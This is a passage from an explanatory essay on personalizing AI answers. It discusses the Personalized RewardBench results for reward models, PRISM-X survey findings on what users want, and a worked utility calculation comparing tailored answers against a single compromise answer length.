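Reward models face the same problem when judging answers for a particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question came with about five criteria for what that user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

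The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalization. But the main scores come from models that were given no information about the user, so these scores measure how often an answer written for one person also looks better in general.

Human annotators rated the preferred answers around 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, so the pairs also differ somewhat in general quality. The top score went to Gemini 3 Flash, which had written all the answers and might have recognized the ones it wrote while it could see the criteria.

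The more informative experiment gave reward models up to ten of the user's past questions. Adding these directly made the models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often passed its original level. Like a reader's custom instructions, the list specifies what to look for, so the reward model doesn't have to infer which past questions are relevant.

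Reward models designed for personalization scored lower than the best general ones. The strongest reached 59% to 68%, depending on the method and subject area, compared with 72% to 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test put the personalized models at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues had trained them on a different collection. Several of the methods are also meant to learn from many judgments by the same person, but the benchmark has only one question per user.

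The benchmark also concerns readers' needs more than style. It was checked to make sure that superficial stylistic differences didn't give away the preferred answer. This suits its purpose, but it means the scores are little evidence of who wants short or warm answers.

### Personalized or pooled?

The argument for personalized training is that no single model can satisfy readers who want opposite things. In the earlier example with three lengths, mean utility would be 1 if each reader got their favourite, compared with 0.86 if everyone got the medium answer and 0.60 if everyone got the long one. People also seem to want personalization. The share of PRISM-X participants whose written wishes for an AI included personalized guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

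The personal vectors in PRISM-X also take little computation to run. They added the equivalent of ten tokens to each prompt, compared with an average of 175 for the demographic descriptions and 581 for the fuller profiles. Learning enough about each reader takes more resources.

The length example shows how much is enough. Suppose a system guesses which group a reader belongs to and gives them that group's favourite. Readers it guesses correctly get a utility of 1. When it guesses wrong, the 40% who like short answers get the long one, worth 0 to them, and the 60% who like long answers get the short one, worth 0.5. If p is the share of correct guesses in both groups, mean utility is

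p + (1 − p) × (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.7p

This beats giving everyone the long answer once p passes 43%, but it beats giving everyone the medium answer only when p is above 80%. A personalized system with weak information can therefore be worse than a good compromise. A cautious system would give the medium answer until it had strong evidence of a reader's preference, much as P-DPO starts new users on the generic vector.

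Asking people gets that evidence much faster than watching them choose. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the wishes they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, although seeing their own words probably made it easier to agree. Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from their ratings or stated preferences (an average score of 74 out of 100) than to infer their tastes without asking (53). Inference from behaviour also wasn't very accurate, since signals such as which model people wrote to most matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

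A stated preference can still be too general. "Concise" might mean 50 words to one reader and 200 to another, and the right length also depends on the question. A product could show a new user a short and a long answer to a few of their own questions, ask which length they prefer for that kind of question, and adjust the setting based on later choices. This would give it a better starting point than the population average, which is still the estimate for most readers after six conversations.
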